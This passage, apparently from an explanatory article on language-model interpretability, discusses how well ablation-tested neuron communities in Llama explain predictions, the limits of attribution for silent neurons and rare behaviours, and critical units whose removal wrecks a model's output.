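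Across all six values of *γ*, communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new passages. The figure fell to 8.7% when one community had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of passages. These are all partial explanations, because the layers outside the tested set remain intact.

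Some of this coverage doesn't depend on the grouping. In a smaller experiment on one million passages, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each neuron in its layer. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of passages, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. This is probably because one neuron alone can sometimes account for a layer's contribution, so any community containing it can pass. The one-layer figure therefore overstates how often a group is needed.

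In the same experiment, activity predicted influence poorly. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation alone, the resulting communities explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of passages, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Ranking them by gradient alone gave 6.3%.

The model may produce the other 90% of its predictions with many neurons at once, but the tests can't establish this. Leiden may have split up neurons that work together, or the ten million passages may contain too few examples of a behaviour. Some groups may also work across several positions in the text, while the search covered only the last one. For example, completing "2+5=" might involve neurons that read the numbers at earlier positions.

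A backup neuron outside a community can also make the community fail the necessity test. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour depends on a few neurons.

### Neurons that the sampled text leaves silent

As in VGG-16, an inactive neuron has an attribution score of zero. Llama's SiLU neurons seldom output exactly zero, but one with a tiny activation is still very unlikely to be among the top five of 14,336. A neuron that responds only to something missing from the passages, such as Gaperon's Latin triggers, would never appear in the graph. The graph would also leave out a neuron whose inactivity indicates that a concept is missing, unless that neuron also mattered on passages where it was active.

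Rare behaviours have the same problem. If two neurons matter together on one passage in a million, they should coincide about ten times in the sample, which is more than the five required for a connection. At one passage in ten million, they should coincide about once, and the chance of reaching five is about 0.4%.

Ranking neurons by gradient alone could select some inactive neurons that would affect the output if they were active. But zero ablation couldn't confirm their influence, so the researchers would have to inject activation instead, as Mueller recommends.

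A group could also pass the tests even if one of its neurons is silent in the unaltered model. In the four-neuron network from the VGG-16 section, the set with the recruited neuron was both necessary and sufficient. This is less likely for the communities here, because every member was influential on many unaltered passages. But the researchers tested a community on a passage if just one member was in the top five, so other members might have been silent on that passage until the sufficiency test removed the neurons that inhibited them. Comparing each member's activation with and without the ablation would show whether this happened.

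### Removals that damage everything

A few units can have a large effect without carrying any particular concept. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 language models and found between 3 and 45 units in each whose removal badly damaged the model's language in general. They added noise to the input vectors of a 30-token text and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then set the highest-ranked units to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

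In Qwen2.5-72B, removing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. The model then scored zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. When asked for the capital of France, it produced a jumble of symbols.

Most of these units belong to the down-projection, the step that turns an MLP block's hidden coordinates into its output. They therefore seem to be output coordinates, each adding up contributions from every neuron in the block, rather than neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 226 million "neurons" in Llama 3 8B, which has only 458,752 MLP neurons.

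In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing four critical units, which are found mostly in the down-projection, raised perplexity from 13 to about 387,000. Removing the 1,000 highest-ranked hidden units from the projections that feed the hidden layer raised it only to 498.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical units aren't just outliers in scale, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since a unit with an unusually large activation would have it at any precision. Their ranking also favours such units because it uses the absolute size of the change.

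The subset ablations look much like those for "an". In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with four critical units, removing any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Redundancy within a group therefore doesn't show whether the group serves one behaviour or the whole model.

Comparing the group with random neurons doesn't settle this either. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, selected 5,228 neurons in Llama-3-8B, about 1.1% of the total, that often influenced predictions of nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Removing them changed the predicted word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The selected neurons clearly matter more than most, but removing Qin and colleagues' units also does far more damage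 than removing random ones, and a model that produces only symbols would fail a part-of-speech test too.

The most direct control is to measure the effect of the same removal on text that doesn't involve the concept. If neurons are specific to verbs, removing them should not make the model worse at predicting nouns. Saki Norouzi and colleagues removed the neurons for all four parts of speech together, so their experiment can't show whether the neurons are specific in this way.

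For the "an" neurons, the 99.7% figure is suggestive but isn't quite this control, because it counts only passages where the community is both necessary and sufficient. It would miss a passage ending in another word if removing the community badly damaged the prediction but keeping it didn't preserve the prediction. Measuring the KL divergence on random passages that end in other words would detect such cases.

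Some of the damaged model's errors also suggest that it lost something specific. It produced "crucial" in place of "essential", which makes sense in the sentence but can't follow "an", and it produced capitals of other states when the Texas neurons were suppressed. Strings of backslashes or broken symbols suggest general damage instead.

A sufficiency test also helps, since units that the whole model needs will usually not be enough to preserve a particular prediction when the rest of their layers is removed. The test can fail if a layer's only important function on a passage is a general one, because the few neurons that perform it would then pass all three of Shilov and colleagues' conditions, whatever the passage was about. Setting aside the 17 always-on neurons reduces this risk, because neurons that the model needs for most text should be influential on many passages.
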